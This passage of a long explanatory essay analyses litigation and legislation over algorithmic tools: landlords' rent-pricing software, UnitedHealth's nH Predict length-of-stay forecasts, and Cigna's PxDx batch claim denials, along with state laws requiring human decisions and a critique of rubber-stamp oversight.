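Yardi, which competes with RealPage, has had mixed results in court. In December 2024 a federal judge in Seattle let renters proceed against Yardi and several landlords, and held that the arrangement they described would be illegal per se. He reasoned that competitors who jointly hand their pricing to one vendor are fixing prices, even if they sometimes depart from its advice. But Yardi won a California state court case without a trial the same year, after an examination of its source code indicated that the software did not use one client's confidential data to set another's rents.

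The kind of data the software used is therefore the best guide to how these cases have come out. Courts have been willing to infer an agreement where competitors knowingly exchanged confidential information through a vendor, but mostly have not where each customer's software ran on its own records and public prices. This is a sensible distinction, since each landlord takes part in the exchange and can answer for it. But the example of the two landlords shows its limit. A vendor could design a program to match rivals' public prices and never undercut them, and if enough landlords bought it, rents would stay up without any exchange of confidential information.

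### New York and California change what a plaintiff must prove

New York and California both passed laws addressing this problem in October 2025. New York's applies only to housing and covers software that collects rents, lease dates or supply figures from two or more landlords, processes them with an algorithm and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord breaks the law by using such recommendations to set rents, knowingly or with reckless disregard, and a vendor can be liable for supplying the software. The law doesn't require proof that the landlords communicated, or even that each knew what the others were doing.

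The New York law is stricter about data than the federal settlement, which lets RealPage train its models on competitors' leases once they are a year old. New York's definition covers past as well as current data and makes no exception for public information. RealPage sued the state in federal court in November 2025, arguing that a recommendation based on public data is speech protected by the First Amendment. If courts accept that argument, legislatures will find it difficult to go much beyond the limits judges have already set.

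California's law, which took effect in January 2026, covers every industry but changes existing law less. It forbids using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, which was already illegal. It also newly forbids coercing anyone into adopting the price that such an algorithm recommends. A landlord who freely follows the software's advice, without any conspiracy, does not break this law.

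The procedural change may be more important. In federal court, a plaintiff who can point only to similar prices will usually lose on a motion to dismiss, because the landlords may each have decided alone. Under California's antitrust statute, a plaintiff now needs to allege only a plausible conspiracy, without facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. She still has to prove the conspiracy, but she has a better chance of reaching the stage where she can demand the vendor's emails, training slides and code, the source of nearly all the evidence against RealPage.

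## Predicted length of stay in Medicare Advantage: UnitedHealth and Humana

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. About half of those eligible get it through Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to provide the cover. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed by patients suing UnitedHealth, cites figures from the research organisation KFF showing that the programme had 30.8 million members and cost $454 billion in 2023. An insurer receives a largely fixed sum for each member, so it keeps more when members use less care. Congress partly intended this, hoping that private companies would control costs better than the government.

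Post-acute care is the care people need after a hospital stay, whether in a skilled nursing facility, a rehabilitation hospital or their own home. Insurers decide whether to pay for it before it starts (prior authorisation) or while it is under way (continued-stay review). If the insurer refuses, the patient has to go without the care or pay for it herself. Unlike the renters who sued RealPage, these patients have a contract with the company they blame, and courts have let their lawsuits proceed because of it.

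### A forecast from similar patients

UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth for $2.5 billion in 2020. Since July 2019, naviHealth had managed post-acute care for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, and it did the same for other insurers. Its forecasting tool, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar people in a database of six million past patients. It estimates how much function the patient will regain, how much therapy and help she will need, where she is likely to go next, and how many days she will spend in a nursing home.

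A forecast of this kind is useful for planning, but it describes a group. Suppose ten past patients closely resemble a new one, and they stayed 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 16, 18, 20, 24 and 32 days. The average is 17 days, yet four of the ten stayed longer. If the insurer had stopped paying for everyone on day 17, those four would have lost a total of 26 days of coverage, while the other six would still have left earlier. The insurer would have paid for 15% fewer days, even though the forecast was exactly right on average. The real tool is more elaborate, but any cut-off set at an average reduces coverage for longer stays without adding any for shorter ones.

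The health news organisation STAT reported that the tool estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day and concluded that she could return to the apartment where she lived alone, according to the Pulitzer Prizes' finalist page for STAT's series.

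### Whether the forecast decides

UnitedHealth has consistently said that nH Predict guides care and does not decide coverage. Its fullest account is in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, work with patients and nursing homes. A coordinator may approve care but not refuse it. If she cannot tell whether a patient still qualifies, she refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. The medical director checks the patient's records against Medicare's criteria, which include a daily need for skilled nursing or rehabilitation that only a nursing home can practically provide. UnitedHealth says that its medical directors make these decisions without relying on nH Predict.

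On this account, coordinators use the tool to prepare for a patient's discharge, for example by ordering safety equipment for the home. They also use it to help choose the date of their next review of whether the patient still needs to be in the facility, though UnitedHealth says the final choice of date rests on their clinical judgment.

The second use matters more than UnitedHealth suggests. A review can end in a refusal, so a forecast that influences the review date also influences when a patient risks losing cover, even if the physician never sees it. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* reports that patients and providers in several states noticed that insurers often stopped paying on the date the tool had predicted. The forecast's influence on review dates could explain this pattern, but so could staff simply obeying the forecast, so the pattern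 is not enough to show which account is right.

STAT's reporters concluded that naviHealth staff followed the algorithm's predictions. In an account of their series *Denied by AI* for the Online Journalism Awards, they say employees were pressured to keep nursing home stays almost exactly to the predicted length or face dismissal. In 2023 they reported that the company had set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days projected. They also reported that secret rules kept some patients, including people with cognitive impairment, from getting any rehabilitation. UnitedHealth has denied in court that it set such a target or disciplined employees for departing from the forecasts.

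If the company had applied a 1% target to each patient, a 17-day forecast would have allowed a margin of about four hours. An overall target is less strict because early departures can offset long stays. A team with 100 patients and 1,700 forecast days could meet it without ending anyone's care early, as long as the forecasts were right on average. But if those patients needed 10% more time, or 1,870 days, the team could allow only 1,717 and would have to cut 153 days of needed care. So whether the target did harm depends on whether the forecasts were too short.

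A physician may also have signed every refusal, as UnitedHealth says, while the forecast determined which patients' cases reached a physician and when. The human sign-off would then be real but limited, and the physician could end up in a moral crumple zone. Data on how often patients stayed well past the forecast with the insurer's approval, and on how long physicians spent on each case, would help distinguish these possibilities. The company's description of its procedures includes neither.

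### Gene Lokken and Glennette Kell

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fell at his home in Wisconsin in May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. He entered a nursing home as a hospice patient, weak and in constant pain. After about a month without physical activity he began to improve, and in late June his orthopaedic doctor cleared him to start physical therapy. UnitedHealth paid for his care from July 1 to July 20. It then stopped paying, saying that more days in the nursing home were "not medically necessary". His therapist's notes from the time mention paralysis and weakness.

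The family appealed, and on August 1 UnitedHealth rejected the appeal, saying that Lokken had no acute medical problems, could feed himself and needed little help with washing. The family kept appealing and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for him to stay until he died in July 2023.

These details come from the plaintiffs. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company admits that it paid for those three weeks and nothing afterwards, and that medical records show the fractures. It denies that it failed to review his records and says it does not know what the family paid.

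The plaintiffs' account of Lokken's care does not include any forecast from nH Predict. They allege that naviHealth's reports rarely reach patients or their doctors, and that employees refuse requests for them, saying the information is proprietary. A family may therefore suspect that software ended a patient's coverage but be unable to find out what the software predicted. Evidence for the lawsuit's central claim, that the tool replaced physicians in cases like Lokken's, has to come from the company's own files.

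A patient who wins an appeal may soon lose cover again, as Glennette Kell did. Kell, from Oregon, had emergency surgery in August 2023 that left her leg immobilised by a metal frame and pins. After she had spent two weeks in a nursing home, UnitedHealth told her it would stop paying. An independent reviewer overturned that decision on September 27, but UnitedHealth had sent a second refusal the day before. The reviewer upheld a later refusal, and she paid about $10,000 herself. After each refusal she asked for the name of the doctor who had made the decision, and she alleges that the company would not give it. When her doctor referred her to a nursing home again after another operation that November, she went home without applying.

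Five of the eight named plaintiffs in the case are now dead people's estates.

### The Senate's denial rates

*Refusal of Recovery*, published in October 2024 by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined how the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers handled post-acute care. These were UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth's insurance business), Humana and CVS, which together cover 60% of the programme's members. Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans 'intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits'* gives the main figures. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. In 2022 its refusal rate for post-acute care was about three times its rate for all prior authorisation requests, and Humana's was more than 16 times its own overall rate.

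UnitedHealthcare was expanding its automation in those years, and naviHealth was part of that effort. The company replied that the report misrepresented its clinical practices and ignored federal criteria that call for closer scrutiny of post-acute care.

The figures are good evidence that UnitedHealthcare became much stricter, but weaker evidence that nH Predict was the cause. All three years fall after naviHealth began work for the company in July 2019, so the figures do not compare the periods before and after the tool. The first year was also unusual, because many insurers suspended prior authorisation for part of 2020 to free hospital beds during the pandemic. The rates cover requests made before care begins, whereas Lokken and Kell lost cover during their stays. UnitedHealth says that its physicians never relied on nH Predict to refuse prior authorisation, and that coordinators stopped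 using it in any part of the process in May 2023. It also says naviHealth does not use the tool for rehabilitation or long-term hospitals, which account for some of the requests in the figures.

### What appeals can and cannot show

The complaint opens by alleging that UnitedHealth knew its model had a "90% error rate" and counted on only about 0.2% of policyholders appealing. Neither figure measures what it seems to, though news outlets have repeated both widely.

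If patients appeal 0.2% of 1,000 refusals, there are two appeals. If 90% of appeals succeed, an average of 1.8 refusals are overturned and about 998 stand. When so few patients appeal, even fair reviewers can correct very few refusals. Successful appeals would therefore cost an insurer that refused too much care very little.

But the 0.2% comes from a KFF study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces, which mostly serve people too young for Medicare. In Medicare Advantage, KFF has found that members appeal roughly one in ten prior authorisation refusals. The plaintiffs also cite a 2023 statement by Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, that over 80% of appeals against such refusals succeed. The table shows what each set of figures implies.

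| For every 1,000 refusals | 0.2% appeal, 90% succeed | 10% appeal, 80% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 2 | 100 |
| Refusals overturned | 1.8 | 80 |
| Refusals that stand | about 998 | 920 |
| Lowest possible share of wrong refusals | 0.18% | 8% |
| Highest possible share of wrong refusals | 99.98% | 98% |

The last two rows show why the appeals don't establish an error rate. Both rest on the assumption that every successful appeal corrected a mistake and every failed appeal challenged a correct refusal. The lowest figure is right if every refusal that nobody appealed was also correct, and the highest is right if all of those refusals were wrong. The true rate is presumably somewhere between, but people with strong cases and families able to help are more likely to appeal, so the appealed refusals are not a fair sample of all refusals.

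The plaintiffs allege the 90% figure only "upon information and belief", which means that they believe it but do not have direct proof. UnitedHealth replied that the figure seemed to describe the whole market, not its own plans. A reversal may also result from documents that the nursing home sent in late. And the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth usually gives in when an appeal reaches a judge, so that no case gets far enough for a court to review it. If that is true, some reversals show only that the company preferred to pay, which makes reversals a weaker measure of error. Even a confirmed mistake in a refusal would not prove that nH Predict had made a bad forecast.

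An independent physician could estimate the real error rate by reviewing a random sample of several hundred refusals, including those nobody appealed. Four out of five appeals succeed, which justifies suspicion, and an insurer that cared about accuracy would want to check the unappealed refusals too.

### Why only the contract claims survived

Lokken's estate and the other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth, UnitedHealthcare and naviHealth in November 2023. They proposed a class action on behalf of members nationwide and made seven claims under state law. Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the claims in February 2025 (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025).

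Tunheim first had to decide whether the plaintiffs could sue. Medicare law normally requires patients to go through several levels of appeal before going to court, and none of the plaintiffs had finished. UnitedHealth argued that the case should therefore be dismissed. Tunheim excused the plaintiffs from the requirement because patients who went without care had suffered harm that later payment could not repair, and because the appeals process appeared futile. At this stage he had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. If UnitedHealth answered each successful appeal with a new refusal and paid the few cases that got near the end, as they alleged, almost no patient could complete the process.

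UnitedHealth also argued that the plaintiffs should have sued the Secretary of Health and Human Services, the official responsible for Medicare. Tunheim rejected this in a footnote because patients can sue private companies that act for the government in Medicare Advantage. The company did not drop the argument, and repeated it in a *Joint Status Report* (2025). If it had succeeded, the Secretary, who had no part in the decision, would have had to answer for a private insurer's use of its own subsidiary's software.

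The larger obstacle was preemption, the rule that federal law overrides state law. In 2003 Congress broadened the Medicare Act so that federal standards for Medicare Advantage plans displace "any State law or regulation" on the same subject, except rules on licensing and solvency. State law no longer has to conflict with federal law to be displaced. Tunheim held that this covers lawsuits under judge-made law as well as statutes, and asked whether each claim would regulate something Medicare already regulates.

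The claim that UnitedHealth had acted in bad faith as an insurer failed because federal regulations already govern which services plans must cover and how they must decide. To rule on the claim, a court would have had to judge whether it was reasonable to refuse care and to rely on nH Predict in deciding. Claims under consumer and insurance statutes in Oregon, Minnesota and California failed for the same reason, as did a claim that UnitedHealth had unjustly enriched itself by keeping money it owed for care.

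The contract claims were different because UnitedHealthcare had told members in its policy documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about their care, without mentioning artificial intelligence. A court can compare that statement with what the company did without deciding whether any patient deserved more days. Tunheim therefore let the plaintiffs sue for breach of contract and of the implied covenant of good faith, a promise courts read into contracts that neither side will deprive the other of the contract's benefits. In June 2025 he clarified that the claims cover only breaches of the policy's terms.

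So the plaintiffs can ask who made the decisions but not whether the decisions were reasonable. UnitedHealth may have broken its contract if it used a tool in place of physicians, even an accurate one, but these two claims would not cover careless decisions that physicians made without a tool. Under the ruling, insurers could also easily protect themselves by writing policies that reserve the right to use software, which would leave members with little to sue over. This is a weakness in the law more than in the judge's reasoning, which follows closely from Congress's broad wording.

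### What UnitedHealth must hand over

The company also tried to keep the next stage narrow. It proposed that the plaintiffs first get only the evidence on whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in refusing nursing home care to the people named in the lawsuit, and that the court then consider ending the case. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, who supervises the exchange of evidence, refused. She settled a further dispute over documents on March 9, 2026 (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026).

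| Subject | UnitedHealth must hand over | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | How it works, its design goals and expected benefits, whether the designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions, and who they were | Its data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and projected savings on those claims | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
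| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute recommendations | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | The AI review board's documents on nH Predict and its members' names, and government investigations of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Facilities | Policies and training for nursing home claims since January 2017 | Policies for rehabilitation and long-term hospitals |

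UnitedHealth objected to handing over documents from before July 2019, when it says it began using the tool. Elkins required them because a change in training, incentives or refusals around that date could be circumstantial evidence of a breach. She also required the company to name the staff involved in a sample of refusals, which covers 300 members of the proposed class, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

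The plaintiffs did not get the code, the rules or the data, because Elkins saw no need for them in a contract case. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* therefore overstates the order when it treats it as a sign that courts may require companies to disclose the inner workings of such tools. The plaintiffs will probably be able to show how staff used the forecasts, but will find it hard to test whether the forecasts were any good.

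The documents, though, are better evidence of intent than the code. UnitedHealth argued that seeking profit is normal business and does not prove bad faith. This is a reasonable argument, since a company could expect to save money by arranging safe discharges sooner. A savings projection that relied on ending stays against the advice of patients' doctors would be far stronger evidence of bad faith. So would evidence that the company paid or punished coordinators according to how closely they followed the forecast.

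### The price of a promise

If the plaintiffs proved a breach, the court would still need a way to measure their losses. They have proposed two. The first is compensation for what each person lost through the breach, such as Kell's $10,000, but this would require a separate inquiry into each patient, which makes a class action harder to run. The second is the "price premium", the extra amount that members paid for a plan with human decisions when they were getting one with software. A single calculation could cover all the members.

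In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add the filed-rate doctrine as a defence against the second measure. Under this doctrine, courts generally will not award damages that amount to replacing a price a regulator has accepted. Medicare Advantage insurers submit bids to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, and those bids determine their premiums. Kell paid $130 a month. If an expert testified that her plan would have been worth only $120 without physicians making the decisions, awarding her the $10 difference would in effect set the premium at $120, although the government had accepted $130.

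The plaintiffs objected that the request was more than a year late. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they point out that their first complaint, in November 2023, described an overpayment and that their July 2024 disclosures used the words "price premium". UnitedHealth replied that it had not understood the theory well enough until a call between the lawyers on April 30, 2026. It told the plaintiffs about the defence two weeks later but did not file its motion until August 10. On the merits, the plaintiffs could point to another insurance case, in which the same court had held that the doctrine does not protect a practice the company never disclosed to the regulator.

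Elkins allowed the defence on September 1 after a 41-minute hearing, without a written opinion, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). She gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their expert evidence. UnitedHealth may now argue the defence, but the plaintiffs may still defeat it. If the defence succeeds, the plaintiffs will have to rely on individual losses, and the company will have a better argument against a class action. The court had not certified a class when UnitedHealth filed its revised answer on September 4, so the case formally concerned only the eight named plaintiffs.

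### Humana

Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer and naviHealth customer, faces a similar lawsuit, which the estate of JoAnne Barrows and other members filed in Kentucky in December 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) dismissed part of the case on August 15, 2025 and let the rest go ahead. The surviving claims largely concern whether the members' contract permits artificial intelligence in reviewing claims, not whether any member was entitled to benefits, according to Mealey's *Judge* (2025), a legal news report. For that reason, the judge found that federal law did not bar them.

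Two federal judges in different parts of the country have drawn nearly the same line. Neither has ruled on whether the insurer broke its contract, and a ruling for the members would depend on the wording of each policy. Humana bought the tool's services from a vendor that UnitedHealth owns, but this makes little difference to the contract claims, because each insurer is responsible for keeping its promises to its members, whichever company ran the software.

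### The federal rule

In April 2023, after Lokken's coverage had ended, CMS issued a rule requiring Medicare Advantage insurers to decide whether care is medically necessary based on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. The rule applied to coverage from January 2024. In guidance issued that February, CMS told insurers that software may assist with these decisions, but that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending nursing home care. The insurer has to reassess the patient and find that she no longer meets the coverage criteria. CMS proposed further safeguards on AI later that year but left them out of the final rule it published in April 2025.

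The 2023 rule forbids what the plaintiffs say UnitedHealth did. It allows an insurer to use a forecast to schedule reviews if a physician assesses each patient, which is how UnitedHealth describes its practice. In its February 2026 filing, UnitedHealth cited the rulemaking in its own support, quoting the agency's view that such checks help to "reduce inappropriate utilization".

CMS can enforce the rule against insurers, but the rule does not let patients claim damages. Patients can appeal, which can restore their coverage but cannot make the insurer change its methods. The rule even made it harder to sue under state law. Oregon, Minnesota and California require insurers to use reasonable standards in judging claims, and the plaintiffs could have relied on those laws if the federal standards had been too vague to override them. Tunheim found the federal standards specific enough, citing the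 requirement to consider each patient's medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes. State laws that require a human reviewer would probably face the same objection if applied to Medicare Advantage.

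## Claims denied in batches: Cigna's PxDx system

UnitedHealth says that a physician made every decision to refuse nursing home care. Cigna, an insurer that covers or administers health plans for 18 million people, makes a similar claim about its PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Nobody disputes that Cigna's physicians signed the refusals, and the lawsuits are about whether signing them was enough.

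### A code match and a signature

A doctor who bills an insurer submits one code for the procedure and another for the patient's diagnosis. For each of about 50 inexpensive tests and treatments, Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses that it thinks justify it. The list for a vitamin D test, for example, has more than 200 diagnoses. After treatment, PxDx checks the codes against the list. If the diagnosis is on it, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the claim goes to one of Cigna's medical directors, who can approve the refusal.

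In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that, according to Cigna's internal records, its physicians had refused more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, one physician working full time could have refused them all in about 100 hours, or two and a half weeks. At five minutes per claim, the same work would have taken 25,000 hours and occupied more than 70 physicians for the whole two months.

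The physicians signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 took ten seconds. The reported average was slower, at a minute for every 50, but that still left no time to open a patient's file. Cigna also sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of the cases they had cleared. One director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, which would take about 40 hours at the average pace.

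Cigna built the system to save money on small claims. Ordinarily, a nurse screens a claim and a physician reviews it before the insurer refuses it, which can cost a few hundred dollars. Suppose 100 patients have $200 tests for diagnoses not on the list, and each ordinary review costs $250. Reviewing the claims would cost $25,000, so the insurer would pay them all, for $20,000. If a physician can refuse them all with one click, refusing them costs almost nothing. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Even if all five appeals succeeded and each needed a full review, the insurer would spend $2,250 and save $17,750.

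Cigna saves money on a refusal whether or not it is correct. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team developed PxDx, said that the system let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. Most of the denials may have been justified, but no published figures show how many were wrong. In 2014 Cigna considered adding to PxDx a test for nerve damage that it had been paying for without review. It estimated that it would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Cigna warned of "a negative customer experience" in its own presentation, but it added the test.

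Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When he appealed, a second Cigna physician upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. His doctor's reason for ordering the test was not clear from the codes on the claim, and few patients would have pursued $350 as far as he did.

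### Cigna's account

Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for routine services and said its software was "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". In an undated statement, Cigna added that it pays 94% of the claims automatically and that the refusals make up less than 1% of all its claims. Its letter tells physicians they can resubmit the claim with a corrected code or appeal. Patients have already received the care, and those who used a doctor in Cigna's network should not be billed for it. The company said that any savings go to its clients, mainly employers, and that medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims.

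These figures are compatible with ProPublica's. If the 300,000 refusals were 6% of the claims PxDx checked, the system checked about five million claims in two months and paid 4.7 million of them without delay. PxDx could therefore have sped up most payments while refusing hundreds of thousands of claims without a real review. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, doubted that speed was the purpose, since the company had been paying these claims before.

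Cigna is right that PxDx is simple, and its dispute over the word "algorithm" matters little. PxDx applies a fixed rule for comparing codes, which makes it an algorithm in the ordinary computing sense, though not machine learning. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an algorithm but admitted using it "to determine whether claims for certain services are medically necessary". Because the software is so simple, Cigna could not use unpredictable behaviour as an excuse.

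In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna says that the physicians looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and that the evidence will show that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. Muney, however, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

If Muney is right, Cigna practised agency laundering in reverse, crediting physicians with decisions that software had made. The result is similar, because the person whose name is on the letter cannot explain the refusal. A former executive who helped conceive PxDx said his team thought it "might fall into a legal gray zone" and that Cigna's lawyers approved it. His account is some evidence that people at the company saw the legal risk, but it does not show that Cigna wanted the signatures as a disguise. The lawyers' reasoning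 would be better evidence. ProPublica reported that the chair of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked Cigna for its legal memoranda in May 2023.

### The ruling of March 2025, claim by claim

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Most Americans with private health insurance get it through an employer, and the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs their plans. ERISA lets members sue for benefits their plan owes them and ask a court to correct a breach by a fiduciary, someone who must run the plan in its members' interest. The six plaintiffs made both kinds of claim, and a third under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over business practices that break other laws.

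In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed on March 31, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California decided which claims could continue.

| Claim | Main question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits owed (ERISA) | Did a term of the plan cover the treatment? | Dismissed for all six plaintiffs |
| Breach of fiduciary duty (ERISA) | Did Cigna break the plan's promise that a medical director would decide? | Survived for Samantha Dababneh, Randall Rentsch and Abdulhussein Abbas |
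| Unfair competition (California) | Did Cigna break the state's rule that a physician must decide? | Survived for Dababneh and Abbas |

The benefits claim failed because none of the plaintiffs identified a plan term that entitled them to payment. Kisting-Leung cited a Cigna policy that treats her kind of ultrasound as medically necessary in some cases, but the policy is a guideline for deciding claims, not part of the plan. The others relied on a general promise to cover necessary care. Drozd allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint, but they chose to go ahead with the surviving claims.

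Three plaintiffs, including Kisting-Leung, lost the other two claims because Cigna had not used PxDx to refuse them coverage. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx refusal produces a distinctive letter and that Cigna had sent none to these plaintiffs. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often hid its use of the system but had no evidence of it. Kisting-Leung was therefore wrong about which process had refused her, an easy mistake to make because patients see only the outcome.

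Cigna argued that it had kept the plan's promise because its medical directors used PxDx. Drozd answered that letting software decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" contradicted the plan's plain language. He reached this conclusion even assuming that the plan gave Cigna discretion to interpret its terms, which would make a court slow to overrule Cigna's reading. As with UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs could sue over who made the decision without showing that it was wrong.

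The state claim rested on section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code, which allows only a physician or another competent licensed professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Drozd reasoned that physicians could not even oversee the software if they spent 1.2 seconds on each request. ERISA overrides many state laws about employers' plans, but not those that regulate insurance. He held that the physician rule regulates insurance because it stops insurers from offering Californians a cheaper policy in which software makes the decision.

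Rentsch lost his state claim because he had waited too long. The plaintiffs themselves alleged that a 2016 denial letter mentioned PxDx, so he could not argue that he had no way to find out before 2023. Cigna has since denied sending that letter, though it admits using PxDx that year to deny his claim for a drug test.

Drozd had to assume that the allegations were true, except on whether three of the plaintiffs had been through PxDx, where he weighed evidence. He therefore did not find that the physicians took 1.2 seconds, that they failed to exercise judgment, or that any refusal was mistaken. His reading of "medical director" is more likely to last because it interprets a text, but other courts need not follow it. Cigna can also still try to prove that its physicians did more than push a button.

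The remedy may also be modest. Drozd held that the plaintiffs could seek an order changing how Cigna handles claims, and left open whether they could also recover money for breach of fiduciary duty. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna describes all three remaining plaintiffs as former members of its plans, and federal courts are reluctant to grant such an order to people the practice no longer affects.

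### Where the two cases stand

By August 24, 2026, when the parties filed their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), only Dababneh and Rentsch remained as plaintiffs. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had questioned its first corporate representative in April. The parties agreed to question the last representative from October 13 to 15 and proposed October 29 as the date for the plaintiffs to seek approval of a class action. Trial was set for November 30, 2027.

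Amy Snyder and others filed a similar case in Connecticut on November 2, 2023. Cigna asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that it relied on a misleading news article, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023). The two sets of plaintiffs now share evidence, and Cigna's witnesses testify only once for both cases. Neither case had reached trial by the autumn of 2026, more than three years after the news reports.

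### Laws that require a human decision

California's legislature responded with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. It covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so it applies even if an insurer calls its system a code match. The software may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or other competent professional must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Insurers must also check the software's performance periodically, let regulators inspect it, and make sure it doesn't rely solely on data about groups of patients.

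California already required a licensed decision-maker under section 1367.01(e) when Cigna was using PxDx. SB 1120 adds detail about what the decision-maker must consider, and a physician who saw only two codes and a coverage policy would have difficulty meeting those requirements.

Other states have taken different approaches:

| State | Main rule | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois (HB 2472) | Only a clinical peer, a professional with suitable qualifications, may refuse care as medically unnecessary, even if the insurer uses an automated process | January 2025 |
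| Texas (SB 815) | An automated system may not make a refusal "wholly or partly" | September 2025 |
| Maryland (HB 820) | Software must use the patient's own clinical information and may not refuse, delay or change care | October 2025 |
| Nebraska (LB 77) | Artificial intelligence may not be the sole basis for a refusal, and insurers must disclose that they use it | January 2026 |
| Arizona (HB 2175) | A medical director must review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgment | July 2026 |

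Arizona's law addresses PxDx most directly because it forbids batch approval regardless of the technology the insurer uses. Nebraska's is the easiest to satisfy formally, since an insurer can say that a physician's approval was a second basis for the refusal. The Texas rule doesn't specify how much a physician must do before the refusal counts as hers, although it sounds the strictest.

State regulators do most of the enforcing. California's Department of Managed Health Care can fine a health plan for each failure to comply, and a wilful violation is a crime. Texas's insurance commissioner may audit an insurer's automated system at any time, and Maryland's insurers must report whether they used such tools in their refusals. Patients in California may also be able to sue, because Drozd's ruling let patients use the older part of the same section in a private lawsuit.

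All these laws have the same gap, because ERISA shields self-funded plans from state insurance law. In these plans, the employer pays its workers' medical bills itself and hires a company such as Cigna only to process the claims. About two-thirds of workers with employer health insurance are in a self-funded plan. For most of them, any duty to have a physician decide claims has to come from federal law or from the wording of the plan.

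### When the required human is a rubber stamp

The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and found that people are generally bad at this oversight, because they defer to mistaken recommendations and often override good ones. The policies can then make matters worse by making a faulty system look safe and shifting responsibility for its errors from the institution that chose it to the employee who uses it. Green wrote about government, but the argument applies at least as well to an insurer that profits from speed.

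PxDx supports the objection. State laws already required physician involvement, and Cigna had physicians sign the denials. Their signatures let the company tell patients that a doctor had found their test unnecessary, which sounds more authoritative than saying that two codes did not match. The signatures also exposed the medical directors to blame. ProPublica named several of them, although the company had designed the process and measured how fast they worked.

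Legislators can regulate the review as well as the reviewer. They can require enough time, access to the patient's records, training, and a log of which files the physician opened. This is practical, since the evidence against Cigna came from its own count of cases and the seconds spent on them. A regulator could also compare how often each physician disagrees with the software, and could insert some plainly wrongful refusals into the queue to identify physicians who approve them all without reviewing them.

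Such rules would have stopped what ProPublica described, but they address only part of Green's objection. A physician can wait five minutes and then click, and the software's decision to mark a claim for refusal may sway even a conscientious one. Green wants institutions to show that the proposed oversight works in practice before they adopt a system. For insurers, that could mean testing whether physicians who see the software's decision catch as many errors as those who don't.

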